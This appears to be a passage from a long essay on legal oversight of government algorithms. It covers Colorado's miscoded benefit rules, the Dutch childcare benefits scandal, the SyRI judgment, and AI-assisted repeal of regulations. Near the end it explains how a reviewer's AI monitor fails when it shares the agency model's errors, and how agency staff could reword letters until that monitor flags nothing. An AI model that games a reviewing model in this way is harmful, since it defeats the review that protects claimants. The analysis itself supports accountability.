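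Courts could reduce this danger by limiting the presumption to what the auditor measured, and by refusing it unless someone independent chose the sample. A report that lists documents and procedures should count for much less than one based on re-examining 400 refusals.

### Rules that nobody enacted

An audit compares decisions with the rules, but software can change the rules themselves. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how programmers in Colorado put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version. The programmers did none of this because they thought they were translating existing rules into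 code.

Models can drift away from the law in the same way. Abiri, summarising later work by Ryan Calo and Citron, calls this "rulemaking by model iteration". The housing agency's instruction to "add up all payments from the employer" is effectively a rule, since it applies to every claimant and changes who qualifies. The decision to investigate everyone with a fraud score above 70 is effectively a rule too. If the agency had published the instruction before using it, any welfare adviser could have objected that back pay does not count. Publishing the fraud threshold might help cheats, so the agency could show it to the auditor and a parliamentary committee instead.

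Models also change after launch, and it would be unreasonable to hold a public consultation about every update. Caputo would require a new procedure only when a change is material, judged by whether it alters how many people the agency approves, which factors drive the results, how different groups fare, or the basic design of the model. The agency would then have to update its dossier, give notice and explain the effects it expected. If the update in effect rewrote the standard that claimants must meet, Caputo argues that the agency would have amended its rule and would have to follow the usual process for doing so.

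Such a change may not show up in the overall refusal rate. Suppose the agency runs 1,000 old claims through the current version of its model and through the update. Both recommend refusing 200, but 30 claims that passed under the current version fail under the update, and 30 others that failed now pass. If 25 of the 30 newly refused claimants have changing pay, the update makes the supplement harder to get for people in unstable work without anyone at the agency having decided that it should.

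Small updates can also add up. If the agency gives notice only when an update moves the refusal rate by 0.5 percentage points, ten updates that each raise it by 0.4 points will raise it by four points without any notice. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the last one it told the public about. Even so, the trigger would not have helped the warehouse worker, because the mistake about back pay was in the system from the start.

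### Repealing regulations by prompt

Agencies have begun to use language models to review and draft regulations. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that DOGE, the unit behind the humanities grant cancellations, had built a tool to help eliminate about half of some 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had already used the tool to review more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, and an employee said the tool had misread the law in several places. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the transport department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft new rules.

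In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) reads the humanities grants ruling as a warning to these agencies because the judge treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. Ascher does not object to officials using a model to review research or look for weaknesses in a draft, but would rule out any task whose output they cannot meaningfully check.

An agency must give reasons for repealing a rule, just as it must for adopting one. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. A model's finding that no statute requires a regulation would be a poor explanation, since Congress often leaves agencies to decide what protection people need. If officials ask the model only whether each section is "required by statute", every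 discretionary protection becomes a candidate for repeal, so the wording of the prompt is a policy decision that the public may never see.

Caputo's trigger would add little here, because each repeal should normally go through public comment whichever version of the model suggested it. The agency could instead publish the prompt and the model's answer with each proposal, so that people could also challenge how it chose what to repeal. A good audit could not replace this disclosure, because a tool that reads the law correctly 95 per cent of the time still misreads about 50 sections in 1,000. People who rely on one of those sections are entitled to an explanation of its repeal.

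Language models may also write the comments that agencies receive. Caputo says that synthetic comments are already flooding agencies, and suggests that agencies confirm each comment comes from a real person without excluding people who used AI to write one. An agency that summarises the comments with a model should keep the originals and have someone read a random selection.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

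The Netherlands had courts, an ombudsman, a privacy regulator and an inquisitive parliament, but its tax authority still wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits. If a parent could not document part of the cost, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share might have to repay all of it. From 2013, a self-learning model also scored applications to choose which ones staff would check by hand, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

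| Body | What it could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Council of State, the highest court for these disputes | One family's case at a time, and a statute it read as requiring full repayment | Upheld full repayment for years, then changed its reading in October 2019 |
| National Ombudsman | Complaints from a group of more than 200 families whose benefits the authority had stopped | Reported in August 2017 that the authority had treated them unfairly, and called for compensation |
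| Data-protection authority | How the tax authority stored and used nationality, including in the model | Found this unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020, and imposed a fine of €2.75 million in December 2021 |
| Parliament | Incomplete answers from ministers, then internal documents and sworn testimony | Published a committee report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020 |

The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since paid most recognised victims at least €30,000 each, launched a public register of government algorithms and assigned the data-protection authority to coordinate supervision of those algorithms.

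Judges could not have found the nationality factor by reading a family's file. A regulator with access to the system found it, but only after the model had been running for seven years. Judges could see the rule requiring full repayment, which ruined families, and the Council of State later admitted that it had followed that rule for too long. An inquiry into the algorithm alone would have left the rule in place. The ombudsman came closest to the truth early on because he could compare many complaints, but the authority did not have to follow his recommendations. One of the authority's own lawyers advised it in 2017 to compensate the families, but Parliament did not see her memo until 2020.

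### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020 a court in The Hague examined a different Dutch system as a whole. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let public bodies combine their data on people's work, tax, benefits, housing and other matters to flag people for possible fraud. The government had used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers brought the case, and they did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person.

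The state refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The court held that the legislation breached the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to use new technology, but found that the law contained too few safeguards for such an intrusion. Because the model was secret, the court could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated, and people might never learn that it had flagged them. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

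The court ruled against the state because nobody could find out whether SyRI was biased, so it did not need proof of bias. The ruling is one of the clearest judicial arguments for reviewability, but it did not forbid risk scoring or address the tax authority's model. Parliament had approved the SyRI legislation in 2013 with little debate, and in 2024 it passed another law on sharing data between public bodies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

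### Duties now in force

Governments have since written more duties that apply to a system as a whole, but many are weak or have not started.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing, an impact assessment and monitoring for high-impact AI | In force, with waivers |
| EU and UK data-protection law | An impact assessment before high-risk use of personal data | In force |
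| UK equality duty | Attention to how a policy affects people of different races, sexes and so on | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, logs, human oversight and monitoring | Mostly from December 2027 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Documentation, remedies, risk assessment and oversight | Not in force |

M-25-21, the budget office memorandum that defines "high-impact" AI, gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to apply its minimum practices to high-impact systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days. Small, temporary pilots can also be exempt.

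Waivers can be reasonable, since an agency might need to replace a failing flood-warning system before it has finished testing the new one. But the chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so the person who wants a system to launch may decide whether it can skip a test. Abiri notes that the memorandum M-25-21 replaced also required agencies to give people notice, but that the current list of minimum practices does not. Claimants normally cannot sue an agency for breaking an internal instruction, so Caputo wants to make similar duties part of administrative law.

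The Council of Europe's convention would require states to document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, give people enough information to challenge the resulting decisions, and consider whether to ban some uses. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and by June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it by late October, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's treaty record. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

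Signing early gave governments a good reputation and required little of them. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's description of the treaty as "expressive hard law", binding in form but so far mostly symbolic. Signatories already have a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. If it comes into force, a conference of the parties will interpret it and follow how states apply it, but without the powers of a court.

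### Stopping a system

The auditor's report will not help the next claimant unless somebody can make the agency stop using the system. M-25-21 leaves that decision to the agency itself. European data-protection authorities can ban a use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new British body with authority to test systems and withdraw risky ones. They object that one regulator for every sector may lack specialist knowledge, though it could employ specialists or borrow them from existing regulators.

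Courts can also cancel decisions or forbid an agency to make more of them. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision made with a faulty system could leave millions of people waiting, including many whom the fault never affected. He would often let the decisions stand while the agency corrects the problem, or forbid one particular use of the system. If a system has systematically denied benefits to people who qualify, he accepts that the court may have to cancel the decisions.

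As a compromise, the agency could stop relying on the system only for people with changing pay, who make up a fifth of the refusals sampled in the housing audit but account for 16 of the 22 errors. Deciding this group's recommended refusals by hand, about 2,000 a year, would take some 660 hours at twenty minutes each and could prevent nearly three-quarters of the mistakes. The agency should also reopen past refusals in the group, because suspending the system would not help people who have already lost the supplement.

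A power to suspend the system works only if the agency has kept enough staff who can assess income by hand. Otherwise a judge may hesitate to suspend a faulty system, because payments would stop.

### When the reviewer uses the same model

Auditors and judges will also increasingly use AI, because people cannot read 9,940 files in a reasonable time. Their review is a weaker check than it seems if their AI makes the same mistakes as the agency's.

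Suppose the agency's model makes 600 wrong recommendations among 10,000, and an auditor runs the files through a second model that is also wrong in 6 per cent of cases. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the second would repeat about 36 of the 600. If the second model tends to fail on the same files, it might repeat half of them, or 300. If the auditor uses the agency's own model with a similar prompt, it may repeat nearly all of them. Her report would then show almost perfect agreement, which readers could easily mistake for accuracy.

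Buying the second model from another company may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. The test questions were multiple-choice, so the figure for benefit files could be higher or lower.

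An agency could also exploit a reviewer's model without intending to deceive anyone. If its staff know which model the tribunal uses to summarise cases, they can reword their refusal letters until that model flags no problems. The letters would then be better by the model's standards, even though the payslips would still be marked "arrears".

A reviewer can protect her independence by using a different method as well as a different model. Ordinary code can add up wages, leaving out payments marked as one-off, without misreading the file the way a language model might. She can also test her model on the 400 refusals that her staff checked by hand. If it finds only 5 of the 22 errors, she knows not to rely on it for the other 9,540 files.
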